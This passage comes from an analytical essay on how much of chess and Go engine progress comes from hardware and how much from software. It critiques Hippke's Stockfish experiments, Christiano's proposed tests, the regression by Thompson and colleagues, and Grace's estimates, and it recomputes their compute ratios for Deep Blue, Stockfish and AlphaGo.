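The Linpack result leaves out Deep Blue's chess chips. By that measure, Deep Junior used more computing than Deep Blue, and there was no gain.

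The row with 8 trillion compares a sustained rate with a peak rate. If Deep Junior's processors averaged one instruction per cycle, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would have executed 7.6 billion instructions per second, and the ratio would rise to about 1,050.

### Counting Deep Junior's nodes

Comparing nodes avoids the instruction equivalent, but Deep Junior's node rate has a weaker source. The three million positions per second come from Historydraft, a history website that gives no measurement method. The rate is plausible, since the four processors ran at a combined 7.6 billion cycles per second. That gives about 2,500 cycles per position, close to the 2,700 that Crafty needed on a similar processor.

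A user of a computer-chess forum also posted times for Deep Junior 7 and three rival programs to search 36 billion nodes on a 3.07 GHz PC. Deep Junior needed 400 minutes, or 1.5 million nodes per second. Fritz 7 needed 712 minutes, Deep Shredder 1,000, and Chess Tiger 14 needed 1,932, or 0.31 million nodes per second. Deep Blue's match average was 84 times Deep Junior's speed and about 410 times Chess Tiger's. The gain in nodes per second therefore depends on which program represents a period, even among programs of similar strength.

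The comparison also assumes that Deep Blue and Deep Junior were equally strong. The evidence for this is two six-game matches against Kasparov, in which Deep Blue scored 3.5 and Deep Junior scored 3. The Elo formula puts Deep Blue 58 points ahead, with a standard error of about 130 points. At 70 Elo per doubling of speed, a common rule of thumb among chess programmers, one standard error is equivalent to a factor of 3.6 in compute. This is large but smaller than the factor of 64 between the smallest and largest ratios in the table, excluding the Linpack row and the uncorrected draft.

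### Stockfish 8 slowed to Kasparov's level

Hippke's 2020 experiment, which also produced the estimate for Leela on a Pentium, used games between programs instead of the few games against Kasparov. He played 10,000 matches of Stockfish 8 against slower versions of itself and against older engines with established ratings. Halving the number of nodes Stockfish can search in a fixed thinking time represents a machine half as fast.

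Hippke then used posted benchmarks of Stockfish and other engines on old computers to convert the node limits into MIPS, and a list of processors to match the MIPS to years. Stockfish 8 was rated 3407 at about 140,000 MIPS and 2831 at 68 MIPS, so slowing the machine by a factor of 2,048 lowered its rating by 576 points. Interpolating between his data points puts Kasparov's level, which he set at 2850, at 76 MIPS. A 100 MHz 486 processor, introduced in 1994, is rated at 70 MIPS, and he concluded that Stockfish 8 on such a PC would have reached Kasparov's level three years before Deep Blue did.

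Hippke summarized the gain as two to three orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100 to 1,000. His baseline was the leading PC programs of each year. They needed about another decade to reach Kasparov's level, on much faster processors. Using Deep Blue as the baseline gives very different results:

| Basis for Deep Blue | Division | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu's sustained rate | 8 trillion ÷ 68 million instructions per second | 118,000 |
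| Moravec's figure for the chips | 3 trillion ÷ 68 million | 44,000 |
| Match average × 10,000 instructions | 1.3 trillion ÷ 68 million | 19,000 |
| Moravec's figure for the processors alone | 1,000 MIPS ÷ 68 MIPS | 15 |
| Nodes, match average | 126 million ÷ 6,200 nodes per second | 20,000 |

The gain of 15 is a fair comparison of Deep Blue's general-purpose processors with a 486, but those processors searched less than 1% of the positions.

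The last row uses a posted speed for Stockfish 8 on a 75 MHz Pentium, 6,200 nodes per second, as a stand-in for the 486. The next slowest machine with a posted speed is a 33 MHz 386, at 1,000 nodes per second. Using that speed instead would raise the gain to 126,000. The 486's speed falls between the two, probably much nearer the Pentium's.

The larger ratios all reflect both better algorithms and the efficiency Deep Blue lost by searching in parallel, a loss that Stockfish avoids on a single processor. The ratios in instructions also count the many instructions a general-purpose processor would need for methods that were efficient only in circuits. If Hsu had written a program for a large general-purpose computer instead of designing a chip, he would have made different choices, and the ratio to Stockfish would probably be smaller.

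### How firm the 68 MIPS is

Hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory in every test, though he acknowledged that a 486 with that much was almost unheard of. The amount of memory probably matters little at this level, because Stockfish stores a searched position in about ten bytes and would fill less than a megabyte at tens of thousands of nodes per move. The speed of memory matters more. One reader argued that memory has become slower relative to processors, so an old machine should do better than its MIPS rating suggests. Posted speeds suggest the opposite, because Stockfish 9 searched 2.4 times as many nodes per MIPS on a Ryzen as on a 150 MHz Pentium. Applying that ratio would raise 68 MIPS to about 160 and reduce the gain of 118,000 to about 50,000.

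The ratings are also hard to compare, because Kasparov earned his against people, Stockfish's comes from games between engines, and few games connect the two groups. If engine ratings are 200 points too high relative to human ratings, Stockfish would need about 270 MIPS to match Kasparov, and the gain calculated from Hsu's sustained rate would fall to 29,000. Deep Blue never played enough public games to earn a rating. Hippke put it at 2900, a figure he called a bit arbitrary. Stockfish needs about 100 MIPS to reach 2900, instead of 76.

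Games between versions of one program tend to exaggerate rating differences. Hippke played slowed versions of Stockfish against the full-speed version, so he may have underestimated the slowed versions' strength. If he did, Stockfish could match Kasparov on an even slower machine. His games against older engines reduce this error but may not remove it.

Each of these corrections changes the gain by a factor of about four or less, but the gain ranges from 15 to 118,000 depending on the unit.

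### The 2021 revision

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) describes a similar experiment in enough detail for others to repeat it. Hippke started from an engine rating list that puts Stockfish 8 at 3302 Elo on one core of a 2.4 GHz Athlon 64, playing 40 moves in 15 minutes, or 22.5 seconds per move. At 777,000 nodes per second, Stockfish searches about 17.5 million nodes per move. He then matched Stockfish against a copy with half as much time, subtracted the Elo that the copy lost, and repeated this twelve times.

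This time he recorded the results by nodes per move. The numbers are the same as those in his 2020 list, where he had labelled them MIPS:

| MIPS in 2020, or thousands of nodes per move in 2021 | Elo, 2020 | Elo, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476 | 3318 | 3302 |
| 1,092 | 3181 | 3205 |
| 273.1 | 3051 | 3030 |
| 136.5 | 2955 | 2977 |
| 68.3 | 2831 | 2802 |
| 34.1 | 2671 | 2716 |
| 4.3 | 1910 | 1903 |

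In 2020 he had apparently treated one MIPS as worth 1,000 nodes per move. If so, his 68 MIPS means about 68,000 nodes per move, which is easier to compare with Deep Blue because it requires no processor rating. Interpolating in the 2021 results, Stockfish 8 needs about 83,000 nodes per move for a rating of 2850. At its match average, Deep Blue searched 22.7 billion positions in three minutes:

22.7 billion ÷ 83,000 = about 270,000

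This is more than 13 times the earlier gain in nodes per second, because Stockfish on the 75 MHz Pentium would search 1.1 million nodes in three minutes, far more than it needs for a rating of 2850. By the 2021 results, it would be rated about 3200 on that machine. The figure of 270,000 is therefore closer to a comparison at equal strength, but it depends on ratings that Hippke obtained by adding up the results of a long series of matches. Some matches had only 100 games, which gives a standard error of about 25 Elo if half the games are drawn. The results are uneven. Halving the search from 273,000 nodes to 137,000 lowered the rating by 53 points, and the next halving lowered it by 175.

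Hippke also changed the conversion to years, now preferring Stockfish's measured speeds on old PCs to a proxy such as MIPS. He estimated that Stockfish 8 would play at Kasparov's level on a PC from 1997, instead of 1994, and that contemporary PC programs reached that level in about 2006. The gap was about ten years, compared with what he described as more like 15 in his earlier chart.

Hippke's chart shows Stockfish reaching Kasparov's level in 1997, which is hard to reconcile with his own figures. He assumed that a good PC searched about 200,000 nodes per second in 2000 and 100 million in 2022. Extending that growth backwards at a constant rate gives 86,000 nodes per second in 1997, so a PC of that year would search the necessary 83,000 nodes in about one second. With 22.5 seconds per move, 3,700 nodes per second would be enough, and with three minutes only 460. A 386 from 1989 had a posted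 speed of 1,000 nodes per second. Hippke may have equated nodes per move with nodes per second, in which case the chart's date is several years too late. He warned that his speeds for the early years could be wrong by a factor of a few, but this discrepancy is larger.

The revision also shrinks the gain over PC programs in terms of compute. Nine years of hardware progress at the growth rate he assumed is a factor of about 13, well below the two to three orders of magnitude in his 2020 summary. The conversion is sensitive to the growth rate, so a gap in years doesn't establish a ratio of compute unless the author also gives the rate.

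### New programs on old hardware, old programs on new

Hippke wrote the revision after a challenge from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Christiano divided progress in chess engines into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for experiments that would separate the three.

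One experiment puts the new program on old hardware. The old program runs on a typical machine of its time, and the tester reduces the new program's compute until the two are equally strong. This measures progress at the task the old program was designed for.

The other experiment puts the old program on new hardware. The new program runs on a typical modern machine, and the tester increases the old program's compute until it catches up. The measured gain includes the same progress plus adaptation to bigger computers. The two results might differ widely. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new program needs 1% of the old machine's compute to match the old program, a 100-fold gain, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new machine's compute to match the new program.

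Diminishing returns can produce such a difference even without any adaptation. Suppose a new program is exactly 100 Elo stronger than Stockfish 8 at every number of nodes and equally fast. In the 2021 results, gaining 100 Elo near Kasparov's level takes about 1.8 times the compute, so the new program could match Stockfish 8 there with slightly more than half the nodes. At the top of the same list, going from 1.1 million nodes per move to 17.5 million adds only 97 Elo, so Stockfish 8 would need about 16 times the compute to catch up with the new program. The two experiments would therefore measure the same software improvement as gains of 1.8 and 16.

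How quickly returns diminish also varies between programs. Stockfish 8 gained less than 70 Elo per doubling above about 1 million nodes per move, whereas in a similar test Houdini 3's gain did not fall below 70 until about 4 million. A gain measured for one pair of programs at one strength therefore cannot be applied to another pair.

Christiano later used results from Hippke to compare Stockfish 8 with the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship. Stockfish 8 would have needed about a fiftieth of Fritz's compute to win it. At the 1995 level of play, faster hardware had contributed a factor well over 1,000, so it looked much more important than software. At the 2015 level, software looked more important, because Fritz could hardly reach that level on any machine. Christiano added that the gain would be much more extreme if the baseline were Deep Blue instead of Fritz.

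Old programs are hard to test on new hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke played Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, against a then-current Stockfish, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. By the Elo formula, that result implies a gap of at least 1,130 points with about 95% confidence, but it sets no upper limit. Rating lists put Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium 1,129 points behind Stockfish 13, and the gap should have been smaller with Rebel on a modern computer. Either the ratings are unreliable over such a large gap or Rebel was not running properly. It needed an adaptor to communicate with the testing software, and Hippke had to allow it an extra second to keep it from losing on time.

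### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish on the same computer. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much time (range 30 to 35) as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. The comparison requires no instruction equivalent, MIPS rating or node count. Because the hardware was the same, the ratio applies to processor time and the cost of renting the computer, and approximately to energy.

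Over the same eight years, the search speed of a good processor for under $1,000 rose about eightfold, from 10 million nodes per second on an Intel i7-4770K to 78 million on an AMD 5950X. Software therefore contributed five doublings and hardware three. This slightly overstates the hardware gain, since the newer processor has 16 cores instead of 4 and extra threads add fewer useful nodes.

Hippke also used Elo ratings to split the progress between compute and algorithms. Eight times the compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. The difference between the two versions is 379 points in a rating list of many engines and 631 in the Stockfish developers' own tests. Comparing these figures, he attributed 30% to 50% of the Elo progress to compute and the rest to algorithms.

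These percentages use the wrong total. The difference of 379 or 631 points is between programs on equal hardware, so it is all due to software, and the gain from hardware must be added to it. A user who replaced both the processor and the program would gain roughly 189 + 379 = 568 points, a third of them from hardware. If software contributed 631 points, hardware's share would be 23%.

The 189 points are also hard to reconcile with the factor of 32. The first three doublings, an eightfold increase, would add 63 points each. The other two would then have to add 95 points each to close a gap of 379, or 221 each to close one of 631, although each doubling normally adds less than the one before. The Elo figures probably come from incompatible scales. The factor of 32 is more dependable because finding the time at which two programs score equally doesn't require adding up ratings.

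Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less and assumed that longer games would give the same result. If the newer version benefits more from extra time, the factor would be larger in longer games. His example command uses Stockfish 14 instead of 13 and gives the newer program twice as much time as the older one, so these aren't the exact settings that produced his result.

Hippke left out databases of solved endgames, one of several other influences he considered minor. He thought they were worth about 50 Elo. But at the top of the curve for Stockfish 8, 50 Elo is equivalent to about six times the compute. Because a small difference in Elo can correspond to a large ratio of compute, both programs need the same databases or none.

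An earlier test on Crafty led to almost the opposite conclusion. *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* (VandeWettering, 2014) describes how Hyatt compared his 2010 and 1995 versions on the same hardware and found the newer one 360 Elo stronger. His experiments suggested that each doubling of speed added about 80 Elo, so a thousandfold improvement in hardware over the period would add about 800. Software would then account for about a third of the total gain. Hyatt doubted that the two gains added up to more than 1,100 points, but thought the proportion was about right.

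At 80 Elo per doubling of compute, a software gain of 360 Elo is equivalent to about 23 times more compute over 15 years, compared with 32 times over eight years for Stockfish. The two programs improved at somewhat different rates, but most of the difference in software's estimated share of progress comes from hardware, which improved a thousandfold in one period and eightfold in the other. Estimates that software contributed a third or two-thirds of progress in chess therefore depend as much on the chosen years and processors as on the software.

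Before his experiment, Hippke made a rough prediction in a reply to Christiano. He attributed 700 Elo to eight years of software progress and 375 Elo to a 400-fold increase in compute, assuming 70 Elo per doubling, and rounded the shares to 70% and 30%. At that rate, however, 375 Elo corresponds to about a 40-fold increase. A 400-fold increase would add about 605 Elo and reduce software's share to 54%. He later measured an eightfold increase, which is much lower than either 40-fold or 400-fold.

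### Programs written for the machine

Running both versions on one machine avoids converting between machines, but the test still favors Stockfish 13. Its developers wrote it for processors like those in the test, and part of its advantage comes from using them well.

The clearest example is the neural network that Stockfish has used since version 12. In the SPEC benchmark of Stockfish 15, the same search took 2.4 times as long with the basic instruction set as with all the processor's instructions. If Stockfish 13 slowed down in the same proportion and Stockfish 3 did not slow down at all, the factor of 32 would fall to about 13 on a processor without the newer instructions. The loss would be greater on a 486, which lacks some vector instructions that even the basic set includes. Stockfish 13 might not run on a 486 at all. One reader of Christiano's post pointed out that its network needs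 more memory than a 1997 PC had.

For this reason, Christiano wanted the modern program to be a version of Stockfish without a network. He also wanted to exclude anything produced with more computing than the old program's developers had available, such as endgame databases and heuristics learned from very large numbers of games. Stockfish 13 does not qualify because its network was learned in this way.

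Memory and threads favour newer programs in the same way. Programmers in the 1990s designed engines for small tables of stored positions, and most engines from before about 1996 could not use several processors or used them inefficiently. Rebel would leave most of a 16-core machine with gigabytes of memory idle. Adapting it to use the whole machine would make the comparison fairer but would mean writing new software.

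The bias reverses on old hardware. To run Stockfish 8 on early PCs, people had to recompile it for smaller instruction sets, and Hippke thought that running it otherwise unchanged might make it a few times slower than it could be. Stockfish's developers also test most changes in fast games on modern machines, at a few million nodes per move, and nobody tunes the program for 83,000 nodes per move. A modern programmer who wrote specifically for a 486 could probably match Kasparov with less compute than Stockfish 8 needs. Christiano allowed for this by proposing to use whichever modern program works best on very small computers, even if another plays better on large ones.

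He also asked for the node rates of both programs on both machines, and for their strength at each number of nodes under the old and new memory limits. The four node rates would show how much of a program's advantage depends on the hardware. Suppose the new program searches 10 million nodes per second on the new machine and 10,000 on the old one, while the old program searches 5 million on the new machine and 20,000 on the old one. The new program then searches twice as fast as the old program on the new machine and half as fast on the old one. If it needed a tenth as many nodes for equal strength on both machines, it would reach that strength 20 times as fast as the old program on the new machine and 5 times as fast on the old one.

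## A study that counts chess in positions and Go in gigaflops

Hippke compared a few programs under controlled conditions. Thompson and colleagues instead collected the ratings and computing power of dozens of historical programs, and fitted a straight line to Elo against the logarithm of computing power. They did this for both chess and Go, with a different unit for each game:

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
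| Unit of computing power | Positions per second | Gigaflops |
| Elo gained per tenfold increase | 242 | 246 |
| Variance explained | 88% | 49% |
| Yearly growth in computing power | 38% | 95% |

The variance explained measures how closely the programs follow the line. It is 100% if every program lies exactly on the line and 0% if the line doesn't help predict ratings. The chess result works out to about 73 Elo per doubling, close to the programmers' rule of thumb of 70.

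### A program's speed and a chip's peak

Manso's 2021 thesis on the same data explains how Thompson and colleagues assembled them. The 46 chess computers range from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. Only 35 had a known speed in positions per second. For eight others, the team estimated the speed from a MIPS rating or a search depth, using the average relationship among programs. These estimates assume that each program did a typical amount of work per node, so they hide the differences that matter most when converting speeds to operations.

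For Go, the team added up the theoretical speed of each machine's chips. They calculated a CPU's speed by multiplying its number of cores by its clock speed and by the number of 32-bit floating-point operations per cycle, and took the figures for GPUs and TPUs from published specifications.

The Go figure is the peak rate of the hardware, while the chess figure is the speed a program achieved on its hardware. If a chess engine's code is rewritten to run twice as fast on the same computer, the engine counts as having twice the computing power in this study. The same improvement to a Go program would leave its gigaflops unchanged, and any gain in Elo would count as better software. Part of the gap between 88% and 49% may come from this difference in units.

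Gigaflops also suit some Go machines badly, since Jouppi and colleagues list no floating-point rate at all for the first-generation TPU.

### When the conversion factor cancels out

The chess line has the form

Elo = a + b × log₁₀(nodes per second)

If every program used the same number of operations per node, k, the same line in operations per second would be

Elo = (a − b × log₁₀ k) + b × log₁₀(operations per second)

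Converting positions to operations at a fixed rate changes only the constant in the thesis's fit, which has a = 1,078 and b = 242. At 4,000 operations per node, a falls to about 205, but a tenfold increase in computing power still adds 242 Elo. The variance explained is also unchanged, because every point shifts by the same amount along the logarithmic compute axis. Both results would also hold at 40,000 operations per node, as long as the number was the same for every program.

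If k, the number of operations per node, doubled every ten years while nodes per second grew by 38% a year, operations per second would grow by 48% a year. The slope would then fall to about 200 Elo per tenfold increase in operations per second. The variance explained would also change, by an amount that depends on how closely each program followed the trend. Computing power would still be associated with a gain of about 34 Elo a year, because the faster growth offsets the lower slope.

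Upgrading from Stockfish 8 to Stockfish 15 shows the problem more directly. A processor core that executes 6.3 billion instructions per second would search about 1.6 million nodes per second with Stockfish 8, at 4,000 instructions per node, and 1 million with Stockfish 15, at 6,300. Measured in nodes, computing power has fallen by more than a third. At 242 Elo per tenfold increase in computing power, that counts as a loss of 48 Elo, so software's estimated contribution is 48 Elo higher than the real improvement. If computing power is measured in instructions instead, it hasn't changed, and the whole improvement is due to software.

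Differences between types of program have a much larger effect. The next table combines four engines from the earlier comparisons:

| Engine | Elo | Nodes per second | Operations per node | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6, 90 MHz Pentium | 2418 | 25,000 | 3,600 | 90 million |
| Deep Blue | 2900 | 126 million | 10,000 | 1.3 trillion |
| Stockfish 8, 44 cores | 3400 | 60 million | 4,000 | 240 billion |
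| AlphaZero | 3452 | 60,000 | 2.87 billion | 172 trillion |

The ratings are rough. Rebel's is 1,129 points below the 3547 that the thesis gives for Stockfish 13, Deep Blue's is the figure Hippke called a bit arbitrary, and Stockfish 8's is a round number near the top of his 2020 list. AlphaZero's is 52 points higher, in line with its match score. Rebel's node rate is Hyatt's guess, and its operations per node assume one instruction per cycle. Fitting lines to these engines gives:

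| Engines included | Elo per tenfold, in nodes | Variance explained | Elo per tenfold, in operations | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 74 | 9% | 157 | 71% |
| Without AlphaZero | 196 | 67% | 170 | 59% |

When all four engines are included, measuring compute in operations instead of nodes shifts most of the credit from algorithms to computing power. AlphaZero has the highest rating and one of the lowest node rates, so counting nodes makes its strength look like the result of better software, even though it performed by far the most operations.

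Without AlphaZero, the same switch moves the split slightly towards algorithms, because Deep Blue did more work per node than Stockfish 8 and was weaker. At 40,000 instructions per Deep Blue position, the variance explained would fall further, to 48%. Four engines are far too few to support estimates about chess in general, but they show that the direction of the change depends on which programs are in the data. Most programs in the historical data are conventional, so the smaller change, without AlphaZero, better indicates how the result from that data might move.

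The thesis also fits a line to the logarithm of Elo, which gives computing power an exponent of 0.05. Changing the unit of computing power by a constant factor doesn't affect this exponent, but moving the zero point of the Elo scale does. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would make the exponent smaller without changing any predicted scores. The result in Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power would stay the same.

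### What 88 percent does not measure

The 88% is a share of variance, and two things that grow together can explain each other's variance without either being the only cause of progress. The figure therefore doesn't establish what share of progress came from computing power, although Zewe (2022), in *Q&A*, an interview with Thompson for MIT News, introduces the results that way, as the percentage of "improvements" that computing power can explain.

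Suppose faster hardware had added exactly 20 Elo every year, and better software another 20. A plot of Elo against the logarithm of computing power would be a straight line, with 100% of the variance explained, although hardware had contributed only half of the gain. Whatever the unit of computing power, the slope would be twice the true effect of hardware, because it would include the software gains from the same years.

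A common check is to compare changes instead of levels, testing whether programs that used much more computing power than the one before also rose more than usual in rating. In their supplement, Thompson and colleagues report that the chess slope then drops to 93 Elo per tenfold increase, and the variance explained to 3%. Each change combines the errors in two ratings and two speeds, which pushes both results towards zero, so the drop doesn't show that computing power hardly matters. It does show that most of the 88% comes from the shared upward trend.

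In the interview with Zewe, Thompson responds to the problem of causation by saying that organizations test whether more computing helps before they pay for it. Weather forecasters, for example, run a model for twice as long to see whether its predictions improve. Chess programmers have run similar tests many times, and nobody disputes that more computing makes a program stronger. In those tests, however, the gain from each doubling of computing shrinks as a program gets stronger, whereas the historical line is straight over six decades. The most likely reason for the difference is that new software made better use of faster machines.

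Thompson says much the same about weather models, whose users must "constantly redesign" their algorithms to use 10 or 100 times more computing power. The thesis explicitly counts such improvements as part of computing power's contribution, including less efficient methods that perform better once enough computing power is available. Christiano would count them separately, as software adapted to bigger computers. Under the thesis's definition, computing power can account for a high share of progress even when a great deal of work went into algorithms.

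### AlphaGo and the factor of 7,500

Thompson and colleagues also compare the machines that beat the best human players at each game. They conclude that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used more than 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. The calculation uses neither positions nor gigaflops:

(1,920 CPUs + 280 GPUs + 48 TPUs) × 16 = about 36,000 "processor equivalents"

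36,000 ÷ 480 chess chips × 100 = 7,500

The 16 is the number of chess chips attached to each of Deep Blue's hosts, and the 100 is an estimate of how much better processor chips became over twenty years. The thesis calls the 16 a simplifying assumption and adds that the true number may be much larger, since one TPU has about 65,000 multiply units.

The hardware list probably combines different machines. Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* cites reports of 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, of 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, and of TPUs. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that the version that beat the European champion in 2015 ran on 176 GPUs, and the version that beat Lee ran on 48 TPUs. Those TPUs make up only 2% of the processor equivalents, although they must have done most of the network's arithmetic.

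The next table compares peak rates. The reports don't name their GPU and CPU models, so the table uses the chips that Jouppi and colleagues tested, a GPU with a peak of 2.8 trillion FLOP per second and an 18-core processor with a peak of 1.3 trillion. Deep Blue's peak of one billion positions per second is equivalent to 10 trillion instructions per second if each position takes 10,000 instructions, or 40 trillion if each takes 40,000.

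| AlphaGo hardware | Peak, trillions of operations per second | Multiple of Deep Blue at 10 trillion | Multiple at 40 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 TPUs | 4,416 | 440 | 110 |
| 280 GPUs and 1,920 single cores | 923 | 92 | 23 |
| 280 GPUs and 1,920 18-core processors | 3,280 | 330 | 82 |
| 48 TPUs, 280 GPUs and 1,920 18-core processors | 7,696 | 770 | 190 |

Even the most generous hardware list gives about a tenth of the published ratio. The original calculation has two large errors that partly cancel. It uses a factor of 75 for the number of processors, but AlphaGo had a tenth as many TPUs as Deep Blue had chess chips. It also uses a factor of 100 for the performance of each processor, but a TPU's peak was 1,100 to 4,400 times that of a chess chip.

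Counting every multiply unit as a processor would make the estimate worse. The 48 TPUs have 3.1 million multiply units, 6,600 times the number of chess chips, and the hundredfold improvement would raise the ratio to 660,000. But each chess chip also worked in parallel, doing the equivalent of 1,000 to 4,000 instructions per cycle, so it can't count as one unit if a TPU counts as 65,536.

The ratio is higher for sustained rates than for peak rates because Deep Blue's chips were busy for less of the time. If AlphaGo's TPUs ran at 47% of their peak, as AlphaZero's did, they performed about 2,100 trillion operations per second. That is 410 times Deep Blue's match average if each position took 40,000 instructions, and 1,650 times if each took 10,000. Hsu's 1995 estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 instructions per position would give a ratio of 5,500 to 8,200. The published figure falls in that range by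 coincidence, because its derivation doesn't consider the work in a chess position.

The ratio also describes only one match, not how much computing Go requires. AlphaGo Zero, running on 4 TPUs, won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. On the same sustained basis, 4 TPUs provide 34 to 137 times Deep Blue's computing. Silver and colleagues rate the final AlphaGo Zero, a larger network also running on 4 TPUs, at 5,185 Elo and the version that defeated Lee at 3,739. The regression for Go predicts that using a twelfth of the hardware would lower the rating by about 265 Elo, but it rose by 1,446. Cases like this help explain why computing power accounts for less of the variance in Go.

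### Grace's subtraction

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) estimates software's contribution to chess by subtracting the Elo gain expected from faster hardware from the total gain. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades, and Grace attributes roughly half of this to hardware. Across all six fields, Grace estimates that algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the total gain.

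The method depends on how much Elo a program gains when only its hardware changes. In the Belle experiments, each extra ply added about 200 Elo at ratings between 1,400 and 2,000. If searching one ply deeper takes six times the speed, that is 77 Elo per doubling of speed. The gain was smaller at higher ratings. Forum users commonly estimate a gain of 60 Elo for doubling a processor's speed and 40 for doubling the number of processors.

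Grace also used a 2008 hardware change by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which maintains a rating list. The association doubled the processor speed, quadrupled the number of cores and moved to a 64-bit system, and the average rating rose by 120 points. After subtracting estimates for the extra cores and the 64-bit system, Grace had only 0 to 30 points left for the doubling in speed.

These values lead to very different results. The table shows hardware's share of a 50-point yearly gain, depending on how often hardware speed doubled:

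| Doubling time | 40 Elo per doubling | 60 Elo per doubling | 77 Elo per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 53% | 80% | 103% |
| Two years | 40% | 60% | 77% |

A share above 100% would mean that software had made programs worse. Grace rejected a similar result from the computer-chess writers Levy and Newborn, who had supported the figure of 200 Elo per ply by showing that it matched the historical gain in ratings between 1978 and 1989. As Grace points out, that match would require almost no progress in software over the period, which is implausible. The same objection applies to the regression by Thompson and colleagues, since its slope comes from programs whose software was also improving.

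In the newer data, chess programs gained 37.6 Elo a year while their node rates grew by 38% a year. If each doubling of computing power adds 60 Elo, computing power accounts for 28 of those points, or 74%. If each doubling adds 40, it accounts for 49%. Grace's subtraction therefore attributes between a quarter and a half of the gain to software, compared with the 12% of variance that the regression leaves unexplained.

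Grace measures hardware in doublings. Within a single program, twice as many nodes per second also means twice as many instructions per second, so the Elo gained per doubling is the same in either unit. But the number of doublings between two machines depends on the unit. From the 386 of 1989 to the AMD 5950X, clock speed multiplied by the number of cores rose 1,650-fold, or 10.7 doublings. Stockfish 8's node rate on the same two machines rose 71,000-fold, or 16.1 doublings. If programs gained 50 Elo a year over those 32 years and 60 Elo per doubling, hardware accounts for 40% of the gain when measured by clock speed and cores, and 60% when measured by node rate.

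For Go, Grace measured computing in playouts, the simulated games of a Monte Carlo search. In the middle of the range, a sixfold increase in speed added about 260 Elo. That is about 330 Elo per tenfold increase, compared with 246 in the gigaflops regression. Part of the difference may come from newer programs using more operations per playout, which raises gigaflops without raising the number of playouts. Playouts also vary in value between programs. The strong program MoGo needed 64 playouts per move to play about as well as the weaker FatMan did with 1,024.

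### Later uses of the two studies

AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats Grace's range of 50% to 100% "with low confidence", and notes that its summary does not cover developments after 2013. Hernandez and Brown repeat Grace's further warning that the estimates are optimistic because people tend to report on problems where progress is fast and easy to measure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) says that algorithmic progress in several fields, including game playing, is on par with hardware progress and typically equivalent to doubling the available computing every one to two years.

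At 60 Elo per doubling, one doubling every one to two years would add 30 to 60 Elo a year to a chess program from software alone. Grace estimates that software accounts for about half of a gain of 50 Elo a year, which is about 25 Elo a year, or one doubling every 2.4 years.

A newer study, Tom Adamczewski's *The relative importance of hardware and software progress* (2022), uses evidence only from chess. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* cites it alongside Christiano's proposal. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke argues against any fixed percentage, because the split between hardware and software changes with the number of years between the two programs being compared.
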